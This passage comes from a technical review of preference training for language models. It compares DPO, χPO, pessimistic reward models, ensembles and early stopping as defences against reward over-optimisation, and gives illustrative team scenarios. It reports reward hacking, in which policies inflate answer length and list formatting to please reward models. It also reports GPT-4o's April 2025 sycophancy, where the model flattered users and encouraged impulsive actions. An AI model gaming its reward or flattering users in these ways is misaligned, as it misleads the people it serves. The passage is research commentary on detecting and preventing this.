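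The measure itself has a more serious problem. For most of the training, the gap was negative, meaning that the gold reward had grown more than the proxy, and the total ignores those periods. In the run with the lowest β, the gap reached about −3 million, probably because the first batch contained no correct answers. The formula would then divide later accuracy by a tiny constant, about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, so an accuracy of 36% would become 3 million. Any correct answer in a later batch would make the gap hugely negative and hide any reward hacking. The low total of 31.1 could be an artefact of an unlucky first batch.

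The proposed cause is also doubtful. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β makes the policy's answers less varied, which gives online training fewer ways to improve and makes it more likely to exploit the reward models. But the three DPO policies had almost the same entropy (0.81 to 0.82), a measure of how varied their outputs are. The theoretical argument is also inconsistent, because entropy falls as β rises in the proposition but rises with β in the proof. The proof's direction is more plausible, since a higher β keeps the policy closer to a varied reference policy.

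Finally, the KL penalty in the online stages also grew stronger as β increased, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the starting point from that of the online penalty.

The closed-form solution for two stages predicts the opposite of the paradox. If the offline stage has reward r₁ and coefficient β₁, and the online stage has r₂ and β₂, the ideal final policy is

π ∝ π_ref · exp(r₁/β₁ + r₂/β₂)

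Raising β₁ reduces the influence of r₁ and leaves that of r₂ unchanged, so a cautious first stage should not increase exploitation of the online reward. Real training can depart from this ideal, as the logic-puzzle experiments show, and cautious offline training might be a bad start for some models. A convincing test would need the same online penalty for every starting point and several runs at each β.

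## Penalties, pessimistic rewards and stopping rules

A KL penalty is the usual protection against over-optimisation, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it had little more effect than stopping training early. This is partly because KL divergence grows very slowly as an answer becomes rarer, while a reward model's errors can grow quickly. Newer methods penalise rare answers more heavily, lower their estimated reward, or change how the policy learns from stored pairs.

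### Why the KL penalty is too weak

If the reference policy writes an answer once in a million samples and training moves all the policy's probability to it, the KL divergence is log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, so the penalty with β = 0.1 is 1.38. For an answer that appears once in a billion samples, the penalty is 2.07, so an extra 0.69 of estimated reward is enough to offset being a thousand times rarer. A dataset of 100,000 answers from the reference policy has about a 10% chance of containing the first answer and a 0.01% chance of containing the second, so the estimated rewards for both are probably extrapolations.

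Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose a penalty that keeps pace with the possible error. It uses the coverage coefficient

C = E[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

where y comes from π, so C is the average factor by which the policy has made its own answers more likely. If ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's answers, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

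average error on the policy's answers ≤ ε · √C

For the policy that always writes the one-in-a-million answer, C is a million, so the average error can be 1,000 times ε. With a penalty of βC, the remaining overestimate is at most ε√C − βC, which never exceeds ε²/(4β), however far the policy moves. Apart from constants, C is the χ² divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

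### A one-line change to DPO

Huang and colleagues build this penalty into DPO. Write z for π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). DPO's implicit reward is β · log z, and their method, χPO, replaces it with

β · (z + log z)

The new term z comes from the χ² penalty, and the logarithm comes from a KL penalty. χPO keeps the KL penalty because a χ² penalty alone can give some answers a probability of exactly zero, and the reward then can't be recovered from the policy. The full method also clips very large gaps between the two answers in a pair. Raising an answer's implicit reward by 1 at β = 0.05 requires making the answer 485 million times as likely under DPO, but only about 18 times as likely under χPO.

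The table applies both penalties to the four-answer example, where the reward model badly overrates the rare answer D.

| β | Share of D, KL penalty | Mean gold reward, KL penalty | Share of D, χPO penalty | Mean gold reward, χPO penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −0.20 | 4% | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 94% | −2.73 | 7% | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 100% | −3.00 | 31% | 0.43 |

The same β imposes a stricter penalty in χPO, so it is fairer to compare each method's best result at any β, which is about 1.07 for χPO and 0.75 for the KL penalty. The gold reward still falls if β is too low, but much later.

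With n comparisons, χPO's true reward is guaranteed to fall short of any chosen policy's by at most on the order of √(C/n), where the coefficient C depends only on how well the data cover that policy (single-policy coverage). In the example, the coefficient is 1/0.19, or about 5, for always giving answer C and 100 for always giving answer D. χPO can therefore compete with the first policy even though the data hardly cover the second. DPO's guarantee, by contrast, depends on the worst-covered policy. Huang and colleagues also show that adding an imitation term to the DPO loss, a popular alternative, does not give single-policy guarantees unless the set of possible policies is convex, which is not true of language models.

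The guarantee holds only if the reference policy generated the stored answers and people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The best β also depends on quantities that can't be determined from the data. The bound contains a factor of e^(2R), where R is the range of the true rewards, so R = 5 multiplies it by about 22,000. It describes how the amount of data needed scales, but is too loose to estimate how much a project needs.

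The experiments trained Pythia 1B on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge. These are win rates at the end of each run, averaged over three seeds:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO tolerates long runs and weak penalties far better than DPO and costs almost nothing extra to compute. With ordinary settings, however, the difference is within the margin of error. χPO also lost 8 points between the second and fourth passes at β = 0.05, so the paper's subtitle, which promises alignment "without overoptimization", is too strong.

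### Ensembles of reward models

Online training can use a more cautious reward instead of a new penalty, for example by training several reward models and treating their disagreement as a warning. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) considers using the mean score, the minimum score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose five models give answer C scores of 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, and answer D scores of −1, 1, 1, 4 and 5. Both answers have a mean of 2, but the minimum is 1.8 for C and −1 for D, and the mean minus half the variance is 1.99 for C and −0.4 for D. If all five models wrongly scored D at about 5, none of these rules would correct the error.

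Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how often models share such errors. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. Reward-model training normally leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt, which would make the minimum of several models' scores meaningless, so they added a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

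The 25 reward models of each size had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, but they diverged on new samples. Two models with different pretraining picked a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining worked best. In best-of-n sampling of summaries with the largest reward models, their mean score gave a win rate of 90.0% over the supervised model, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for single models. Using more cautious rules instead of the mean made little difference, though the minimum was generally worse.

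The gold model in those comparisons was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxy. Evaluating the PPO-trained policies with a separate model, PaLM 2, showed more over-optimisation, so a gold model trained on the same data as the proxy can miss some of it.

The ensembles also failed to stop several exploits. About 8% of the helpfulness answers in the data were formatted as lists, compared with roughly half of the policy's answers after PPO with an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

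Later theory explains why adding members has limited value. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the members' errors are unbiased, the policy's gold reward approaches the best possible at a rate of 1/√n for n members. When the members share a bias, the policy converges to one with the same bias. A simple calculation shows how quickly the benefit runs out. If each error has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

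σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With ρ = 0.5, five models leave 60% of the variance and a hundred leave just over 50%. Measuring ρ on ordinary answers may not be enough either. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) links shared errors to the strength of optimisation and cites evidence that pairwise correlations do not determine how often all the models fail together.

Large ensembles also need a lot of memory and computing time. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) therefore proposes estimating uncertainty from a single reward model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) attaches several small output layers to one shared network, with only 20,480 trainable parameters in total. The layers still score the same answer differently, but they probably share even more errors than separately fine-tuned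 models.

Another option is a single reward model that generalises better. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) trains the reward model's network to keep generating text as well as to score it. With 40,000 comparisons, this raised accuracy on an unfamiliar test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness from 70.3% to 78.7%, while an ensemble of three reached 72.2%. The paper also reports less over-optimisation in best-of-n and PPO runs, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold measure. That model was trained on the whole dataset that supplied the proxy's training data, so it may again miss errors that the two share.

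### A pessimistic reward model without a KL penalty

PET, the method introduced by Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, looks for overrated answers and lowers their scores before the policy is trained. It starts from an ordinary reward model r and fine-tunes it to minimise

(mean r of best-of-n answers − mean r of reference answers) + β · (prediction loss on the human comparisons)

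At each step, the first part of the loss lowers the score of whichever of 64 sampled answers the current reward model scores highest. The second part keeps the model consistent with what people chose. In the four-answer example, best-of-64 would return D about half the time. No comparison includes D, so its score can fall without raising the prediction loss. The comparisons prevent C's score from falling far below B's. The method needs extra samples and another round of reward-model training, but no new human judgements.

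Xu and colleagues then ran PPO with Pythia 1B on Reddit summaries, with and without a KL penalty. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model compared the results with human-written summaries.

| Reward | Win rate with KL penalty | KL (nats) | Win rate without KL penalty | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a penalty, the policy collapsed under the ordinary reward but not under the pessimistic one. A policy can evidently move very far from the reference policy and still write good summaries. But the best result with PET was only 0.6 points higher than ordinary PPO with a KL penalty, and a drift of 114 nats could damage abilities that a summarisation test does not measure. The paper's guarantee does not apply to this PPO policy because it covers only best-of-n sampling with the pessimistic reward.

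In a second test, the policy had to write positive continuations of film reviews. The model that labelled the preference data also scored the final policies, so the score was the true reward. PET with PPO reached 98.3, compared with 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty. This is better evidence that pessimism prevents reward errors from harming the policy, although the task is very simple.

### Reweighting the stored pairs

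*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* observes that DPO's built-in regularisation works only near the reference policy. For small changes from that policy, the DPO loss contains the squared difference between the two answers' log-probability ratios. This term's gradient matches that of a KL penalty, up to a constant, if the current policy generated the answers. With stored answers, the match gets worse as the policy changes, and in a small numerical test with a low β, the two gradients pointed in partly opposite directions.

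The remedy multiplies the loss for each pair by w, the product of its two answers' ratios π/π_ref. Off-policy corrected reward modelling weights old comparisons in the same way. If the reference policy generated the stored pairs, the weighting makes them represent pairs that the current policy would generate. The method caps w because a few pairs could otherwise dominate an update. The printed formula sets a minimum instead, but the text and experiments describe a cap. DPO already computes all the probabilities, so the correction adds very little computation.

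The weight also slows learning as the policy moves away from the stored answers. If half the policy's probability has moved to D and the other answers have each lost half of theirs, every pair of stored answers has a weight of 0.25. If they fall to a hundredth of their original probabilities, the weight is 0.0001 and learning practically stops. The correction stops the stored pairs from pushing the policy further away, but it does not restore the lost probability.

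In the weakly regularised runs on Reddit summaries mentioned earlier, which used Llama-3.2-3B, DPO and most other methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the preference data. The reweighted version kept improving or levelled off, and it stopped by itself at a divergence of about 30 nats. On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred the reweighted version's answers to the dataset's chosen answers 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO and 67.2% for χPO. On AlpacaEval, χPO did slightly better, with 6.9% against the reweighted version's 6.3%.

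### Agreement between several DPO policies

χPO and importance sampling both assume that the reference policy wrote the stored answers. Many public datasets contain answers from other models, whose probabilities are unavailable. PEPO, the method in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, avoids this assumption by applying the ensemble idea to policies.

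It splits the preference data into L separate parts and trains a small DPO adapter on each, using a slightly more cautious loss. The final policy gives each answer a probability roughly proportional to the lowest probability any adapter gives it. Suppose three adapters give answer C probabilities of 30%, 35% and 40%, and answer D probabilities of 50%, 2% and 1%. The minimum is 30% for C and 1% for D. If one adapter mistakenly shifts probability to an unlabelled answer, the final policy therefore changes little unless the other adapters make the same mistake.

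The system can sample from this policy exactly by drawing an answer from one member and accepting it with probability equal to the minimum divided by that member's probability. If the minima over all answers add up to 0.2, this takes five tries on average. A faster approximation applies the minimum to one token at a time.

The guarantee depends on single-policy coverage and does not require knowing where the answers came from. But it applies only when one can list every prompt and answer, and its bound grows with the number of prompts and the square of the number of answers, making it too large to be useful for text. The guarantee also requires about 21 members for one prompt with four answers at 95% confidence, whereas the experiments worked best with two or three. So the theory motivates the method but does not explain why it works on language models.

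The experiments used UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers from many models. DPO's win rate over the initial model on AlpacaEval rose for a few epochs and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's levelled off. At each method's best epoch, the results were:

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with imitation term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

Too many members lowered the win rate, because each one then learned from too little data. Generation is slower than with DPO, and the result is a set of adapters plus a sampling rule rather than a single trained network. This makes PEPO awkward to use before an online stage.

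### Stopping at the peak

A team can also leave the training method alone and keep the best checkpoint. This requires a gold measure, because the proxy reward does not show where the peak is. The earlier formula for how the gold reward changes with λ = 1/β also applies to the proxy reward itself:

dE[r]/dλ = E[r²] − E[r]² = Var(r)

Under ideal optimisation, the proxy reward keeps rising whether the gold reward is rising or falling, because its rate of increase is a variance, which is never negative. Scoring new prompts with the same reward model does not help detect a fall in the gold reward. The validation loss in DPO does not help either, since *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* found that stopping at the lowest evaluation loss selected a worse checkpoint than the best available.

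Gold measurements can be fairly infrequent. If a team measures each time the KL divergence doubles, at least one measured checkpoint will have a divergence within a factor of √2 of the peak's. By the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to PPO, that checkpoint has at least 98% of the maximum gain. Measurement noise is a bigger difficulty. A win rate from 1,000 comparisons has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and the highest of several noisy results tends to be too high, so the chosen checkpoint needs a fresh test.

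Early stopping cannot improve the best performance a training run reaches. In the NVIDIA experiment, online training against a learned reward model performed worse than offline DPO even with the best checkpoints.

Resets are meant to improve the policy during the run. Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, keep a moving average of the policy's weights. At long intervals, they replace the policy with this average and set the average back to the initial model. Training then continues with the same reward, and the only extra requirement is storing the average.

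They tested this on translation from French to German through English. Training rewarded only the German, so the English could deteriorate unnoticed. The scores are BLEU, where higher is better.

| Method | German | English |
|---|---|---|
| No updates to the French–English model | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| With KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| With resets | 32.9 | 36.3 |

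The resets preserved the English while barely worsening the German. Despite the name, smoothing out recent changes may matter more than returning to early weights. The average multiplied its old value by 0.99 at every update, so about 95% of it came from the last 300 updates, while the resets were 23,000 updates apart. In a sentiment task with GPT-2, the advantage over PPO was within the margin of error. That test measured drift and the training reward, but had no separate gold reward.

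### How much of the gap remains

The offline methods make DPO much less fragile, but there is little evidence that they make it perform as well as online training. Online training reached a higher peak in Tang and colleagues' experiments, whereas χPO mainly prevents the later decline, and its best summarisation result was only 0.7 points above DPO's. Importance sampling and PEPO appear to raise the peak too, but their main experiments did not include an online run.

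The PET experiments do compare both kinds of training on the same data:

| Method | Summaries, win rate | Film reviews, true score |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 38.8% | 95.0 |
| χPO | 39.2% | 92.8 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 40.2% | 91.8 |
| PPO with pessimistic reward | 40.8% | 98.3 |

On summaries, all four methods scored within 2 points of each other. On film reviews, where the true reward was available, DPO beat ordinary PPO but lost to PPO with a pessimistic reward, and χPO did worse than DPO. Pessimism thus helped online training more than the χ² penalty helped offline training, so better safeguards could widen the online advantage. These results come from one research group and a 1-billion-parameter model, and the film-review dataset was deliberately small. Neither kind of safeguard can correct an error that all the reward models share and the human comparisons don't rule out; that requires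 refreshing the labels.

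## How to choose for a given project

The choice between online and offline training depends mostly on how well a team can measure quality and how far it can trust its reward model. The table lists six questions in the order a team should ask them, and earlier answers usually outweigh later ones. For example, plenty of computing power does not make up for a reward model that misjudges the policy's outputs. No experiment has tested the procedure as a whole, but there is some evidence behind each question.

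| Question | Favours offline | Favours semi-online | Favours online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a measure of true quality independent of the reward model? | None | Only between rounds | A check on every answer, or regular human evaluation |
| How accurate is the reward model on the current policy's own samples? | Close to guessing | Clearly worse than on old pairs | Nearly as good as on old pairs |
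| Did the preference data come from a model close to this one? | Yes | No | No, but the reward model is reliable |
| Can the project afford sampling during training? | No | In batches | Throughout |
| Can the team buy new labels? | No | In batches | Continuously |
| How bad is an undetected failure? | Severe, with few chances to check | Serious, but the team can check each round | Mild, or quick to detect |

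### Measuring quality and testing the reward model

If a program can check every answer, the team should normally use it as the reward and train online. In the NVIDIA experiment, online training did clearly better when the gold judge itself scored the fresh answers. The team still needs a separate measure of anything the program does not check, such as readability.

A team with neither checkable answers nor raters can build a partial substitute by splitping its preference data in half and training a reward model on each part. The team then trains the policy on one model's scores and uses the other's only for monitoring. Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* describes how Anthropic did this in 2022 with two 52-billion-parameter models. Lambert's chapter *Over Optimization* reports that after about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model no longer carried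 over to the second.

Halving the data may do less harm than it seems. Under the 2026 scaling law, cutting 20,000 comparisons to 10,000 lowers the achievable gain by only about 4%. But the second model is not fully independent, because both models learn from the same people's judgments. If those people favoured long answers, both models will probably score long answers higher.

The measure must also be sensitive enough to distinguish checkpoints. Sun and colleagues found that scores on the conversation test MT-Bench fluctuated too much to show any progress, while win rates on 1,024 user prompts rose clearly during the same training.

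To test the reward model, the team can sample two answers from the current policy for each of 400 prompts, have people or a trusted judge choose between them, and count how often the reward model gives the chosen answer the higher score. At 70% agreement, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points. The team can then compare this rate with the reward model's accuracy on old pairs it did not train on.

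Best-of-n sampling can indicate, before any training, whether the reward model is good enough for online RL. Raters compare the highest-scoring of 16 answers with a random one. This selection stays within 1.8 nats of the starting policy, while a long online run usually moves further. If raters do not reliably prefer the top answer, the reward model is unlikely to support such a run, and offline DPO may do better, as it did in the NVIDIA experiment.

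### Data, computing power and labels

Offline DPO tends to work best on answers that resemble the model's own writing. A team can test this roughly by comparing the average log-probability per token that the reference policy gives to the stored answers with the average it gives to its own samples. If the stored answers are far less likely, the team can train a reward model on the old comparisons and use it to rank new answers from the team's own model. In the Pythia experiments by Swamy and colleagues, training on the newly ranked answers beat DPO on the original pairs by about 6 points.

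*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes an exception in which DPO worked with answers from other models. For the reasoning models, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters wrote the preferred answers, and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected ones. Training a 7B model to imitate the preferred answers lowered its average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, but using DPO on the pairs instead raised it to 72.9. The 7B model had already trained on many solutions from another Qwen model, so the preferred answers may have been closer to its own writing than their source suggests.

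Answers from outside the model are also useful when the model rarely does what the team wants. If it does so once in 10,000 answers, a GRPO group of 64 has a 0.6% chance of containing an example to reinforce. Zhao and colleagues draw a similar distinction between behaviour a model must learn from external data and behaviour that training on the model's own samples can correct.

When answers are long, generating them takes most of the computing power in online training. In Olmo 3's online stage, the reasoning models' answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens. The team used about 5 times as much computing power for generation as for training with the 32B model, and 14 times as much with the 7B model. Short chat answers take far less computing power to generate. Semi-online training needs just as many answers, but a team can generate them in large batches or on separate machines. In Meta's experiments,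 refreshing the copy of the model that writes the answers only once every 10 training updates gave results close to those of fully online training.

Human judgements usually take days to collect, so they suit training in rounds. Sun and colleagues recommend rounds of offline training, each on a newly collected dataset (semi-online training with label refresh), for teams that can afford plenty of human labelling. For teams with a strong reward model or a program that checks answers, they recommend rounds of online training. With the gold judge as the reward, their 70B model reached a win rate of 93.8% on an unfamiliar set of prompts after three online rounds, compared with 85.5% after one. Online training's lead over offline training shrank over successive rounds, so a team that can collect reliable new labels often has less to gain from continuous sampling.

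The more harm an undetected failure would do, the less drift a team can accept and the more checking it needs. If failure would be severe and checks are rare, filtered imitation with a moderate threshold is the most cautious choice, because it limits how far training can amplify an error. DPO does not offer the same protection. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often models agree with users to please them. For Olmo 3's 7B model, the rate more than doubled during the DPO stage and stayed high through the online stage that followed.

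### A small team with old comparisons and no raters

All numbers in this case and the next are illustrative. A small team wants to improve an 8-billion-parameter assistant that answers questions about a company's software. It has 20,000 human comparisons between answers from another model, and no one to rate new answers. It can generate one large batch of samples from its own model and have an outside language model judge 1,000 answers per checkpoint.

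The team trains its reward model on 18,000 comparisons and uses the other 2,000 to test the outside judge, which agrees with the human choices 75% of the time. The judge is therefore a usable but imperfect gold measure. The reward model agrees with the judge on 71% of the old pairs but only 64% of pairs from the team's own model.

The reward model is therefore too weak for a long online run, and the old pairs are a poor match for DPO. The team uses its own model to generate eight answers to each of 30,000 customer questions. For each question, it pairs the answer the reward model scores highest with another chosen at random. The team then trains offline with IPO for one pass, saving a checkpoint each time the KL divergence doubles. It measures win rate against the supervised model.

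| Share of pairs used | Proxy score | Gold win rate | KL (nats) | Mean length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0 | 50% | 0 | 180 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 56% | 1 | 184 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 59% | 2 | 190 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 62% | 4 | 198 |
| 35% | 1.6 | 63% | 8 | 236 |
| 60% | 1.9 | 61% | 16 | 290 |
| 100% | 2.2 | 55% | 32 | 365 |

The checkpoint at 4 nats is the one to keep. The checkpoint at 8 nats has a win rate 1 point higher, but each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the difference could easily be noise. Its answers are also about a fifth longer, and the judge may rate longer answers higher. A team that looked only at the proxy score would keep the last checkpoint and lose more than half of the improvement.

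The chosen checkpoint then needs a test on 1,000 new questions. Someone who knows the software should also read about 100 answers, because the judge may miss confidently stated mistakes about the software.

### A team with a strong reward model and weekly human evaluation

A larger team has a reward model that agrees with raters on 78% of old test pairs and 76% of pairs from the team's starting policy. The team can sample from the policy throughout training, and its raters can judge 1,500 pairs a week. These conditions favour online training, so the team uses GRPO with a KL penalty.

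Each week, the raters compare 1,000 of the policy's answers with the supervised model's. They also judge 500 pairs in which the current policy wrote both answers, to test the reward model. The team pauses the run whenever the KL divergence has doubled since the last evaluation.

| Week | Proxy score | Gold win rate | KL (nats) | Reward model's agreement with raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 50% | 0 | 76% |
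| 1 | 1.2 | 62% | 5 | 75% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 67% | 10 | 73% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 70% | 20 | 69% |
| 4 | 3.5 | 68% | 40 | 61% |
| 5 | 4.3 | 61% | 80 | 53% |

Week 3 looks best, but it leads week 2 by only 3 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 2. The raters can settle which checkpoint is better by comparing the two directly. If week 3 wins 56% of 1,000 comparisons, its win rate is nearly four standard errors above an even split, and the team should keep it.

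The team should stop at week 4; the table includes week 5 to show the decline. By week 4, the proxy score was still rising, but the win rate had stopped improving and the reward model's agreement with raters had dropped by 8 points in a week. The team should return to the week 3 checkpoint and retrain the reward model on its old data plus most of the 2,500 new comparisons between the policy's own answers before resuming policy training. It should keep the weekly comparisons with the supervised model out of the reward model's training data so that they remain an independent measure.

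### Warning signs

| Sign | How to measure it | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy score rises while the gold score is flat or falling | Score the same new prompts both ways | Noise in a small gold test |
| Answers grow longer | Mean length on a fixed set of prompts | The task needs more reasoning |
| Reward models in an ensemble disagree more | Spread of their scores for each answer | The policy has found good answers that are new to them |
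| The reward model is less accurate on new samples | Agreement with new judgements | The paired answers have become closer in quality |
| Answers become less varied | Sample each prompt several times and count distinct answers | The prompt has only one good answer |

Each sign can have a harmless cause, so the best response to a single one is usually an extra gold measurement. Several signs together are a good reason to pause. Low disagreement in an ensemble is little reassurance, because all its members may overrate the same answers.

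Some problems are easier to notice by reading a model's answers than by looking at metrics. Lambert lists stock phrases, repetition, hedging, excessive apologies and flattery among the typical signs of over-optimisation in early chat models.

Growth in response length is worth controlling before online training starts. In the preference data for the chat version of Olmo 3, the preferred answer was often hundreds of tokens longer than the rejected one. For conversations, the team therefore kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. This lowered math scores after DPO, but in informal tests the developers almost always preferred the shorter answers. The model then improved more steadily during online training and ended up better.

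A high training reward can be misleading even when much of the reward comes from fixed rules. In another experiment with Olmo 3, runs on a single kind of task earned higher training rewards than a run on a mixture of tasks, but did no better on benchmarks. Training only on exact instructions raised the IFEval score, but the AlpacaEval score fell. The mixed run did about as well on IFEval and kept its AlpacaEval score high.

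### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to Lambert, when one user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model called this "incredibly powerful".

OpenAI trains such updates with reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says this update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, and the company believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the ratings may not have been the only cause. Lambert puts more of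 the blame on the new signal. His intuition is that reinforcement learning always optimises whichever objective is easiest to improve.

OpenAI's offline evaluations (tests on stored prompts) generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the users' reactions and launched the update. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

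The A/B test was a poor gold measure here because its metrics included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the new reward used. A policy that learned to win users' approval would do well on both the reward and the test. The testers' impressions were less systematic but more independent. OpenAI's first statement on the case, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a brief failure could affect many of them.

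Offline training on these ratings would probably not have prevented the problem, because the preference labels would have contained the bias. In response, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

Public votes are not a safe gold measure either. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) for an "experimental chat version" of its Llama 4 Maverick model. Lambert describes this version as tuned for the site's voters, with long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The publicly released version later ranked far lower.

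### What developers do

Most recent open recipes combine offline and online training, but they disagree about the order. Olmo 3 runs DPO first. For the 7B reasoning model, the team compared the main alternatives by average benchmark score, with 1,000 steps in each online stage:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.1 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 72.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then online RL | 71.9 |
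| Fine-tuning, DPO, then online RL | 74.1 |

The report's reasons for running DPO first are that it improved the model when further imitation no longer could, and that it left the model better prepared for the online stage. The DPO model's outputs were less varied, but it was more likely to solve a competition mathematics problem at least once in up to 32 attempts. Reinforcement learning can then make these successes more frequent. Running DPO first gave a lead of about 2 points, but this is only moderate evidence because the figures come from single runs.

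In Olmo 3's online stage, programs checked most of the answers, while a language model judged general chat. The team dropped the KL penalty and reported that this caused no over-optimisation, which suggests the reward was fairly reliable. The team was more careful with DPO, where scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles stopped improving after about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on competition mathematics were still rising. It therefore tried several dataset sizes and chose between checkpoints using both benchmarks and informal tests.

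Meta used the reverse order for Llama 4: light supervised fine-tuning, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO. Meta said that fine-tuning and DPO can constrain a model too much, which limits exploration in the online stage and lowers accuracy in reasoning, coding and mathematics. It also removed more than half of its fine-tuning data as too easy. Meta used the final DPO stage to address remaining problems with answer quality. It published no comparison of the two orders, so the effect of the order is unclear.

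The two positions may be compatible. The Olmo 3 team built its DPO pairs to teach reasoning, which the online stage then developed further. Meta used DPO mainly for final adjustments, which a long online run afterwards might have undone.

*Ministral 3* (2026), by Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues at Mistral AI, describes models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The chat versions go straight from supervised fine-tuning to online DPO, in which a reward model compares answers sampled from the model being trained. Liu and colleagues report that this matched human preferences significantly better than offline DPO, though they give no figures. Sampling new answers during training was particularly useful against answers that never end. Any answer stuck in a loop automatically loses its comparison, so training discourages a fault that stored answers from another model might not contain.

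They also use the reward model's probabilities instead of a definite winner and loser, much as RPO did in the NVIDIA experiment. If the reward model gives one answer a 70% chance of being better, the loss is lowest when the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

For the reasoning versions, Mistral ran GRPO first and online DPO last, because models trained for reasoning often became worse at conversation. The DPO stage substantially improved the 8B and 14B models on chat benchmarks. The 3B model's public scores hardly changed, but it did better in Mistral's own human evaluations, so the company kept the DPO checkpoint.

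*Limite 1B* (November 2026) describes a less orderly recipe for a small model. After learning from a larger model, the small model had one pass of offline DPO, then alternated between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Continued reinforcement learning eventually became unstable, which the developers attribute to a high learning rate and stale samples. They averaged the weights from before and after fine-tuning and continued training from there.

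Some developers don't use online reinforcement learning. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes how Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds. In each round, Meta used a reward model to filter new samples for supervised fine-tuning, then applied DPO. The reward model scored answers from a recent policy, but Meta never continuously optimized the policy against those scores.

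Their survey also describes a newer approach, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra both used in 2026. Developers first train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, usually with reinforcement learning. A general model then writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that the relevant specialist assigns to each token. One reason for this approach is that reinforcement learning on many skills at once eventually improves some at the expense of others. The final model trains on fresh samples without optimising a learned reward directly, but it can still inherit errors that the specialists learned by optimising one.
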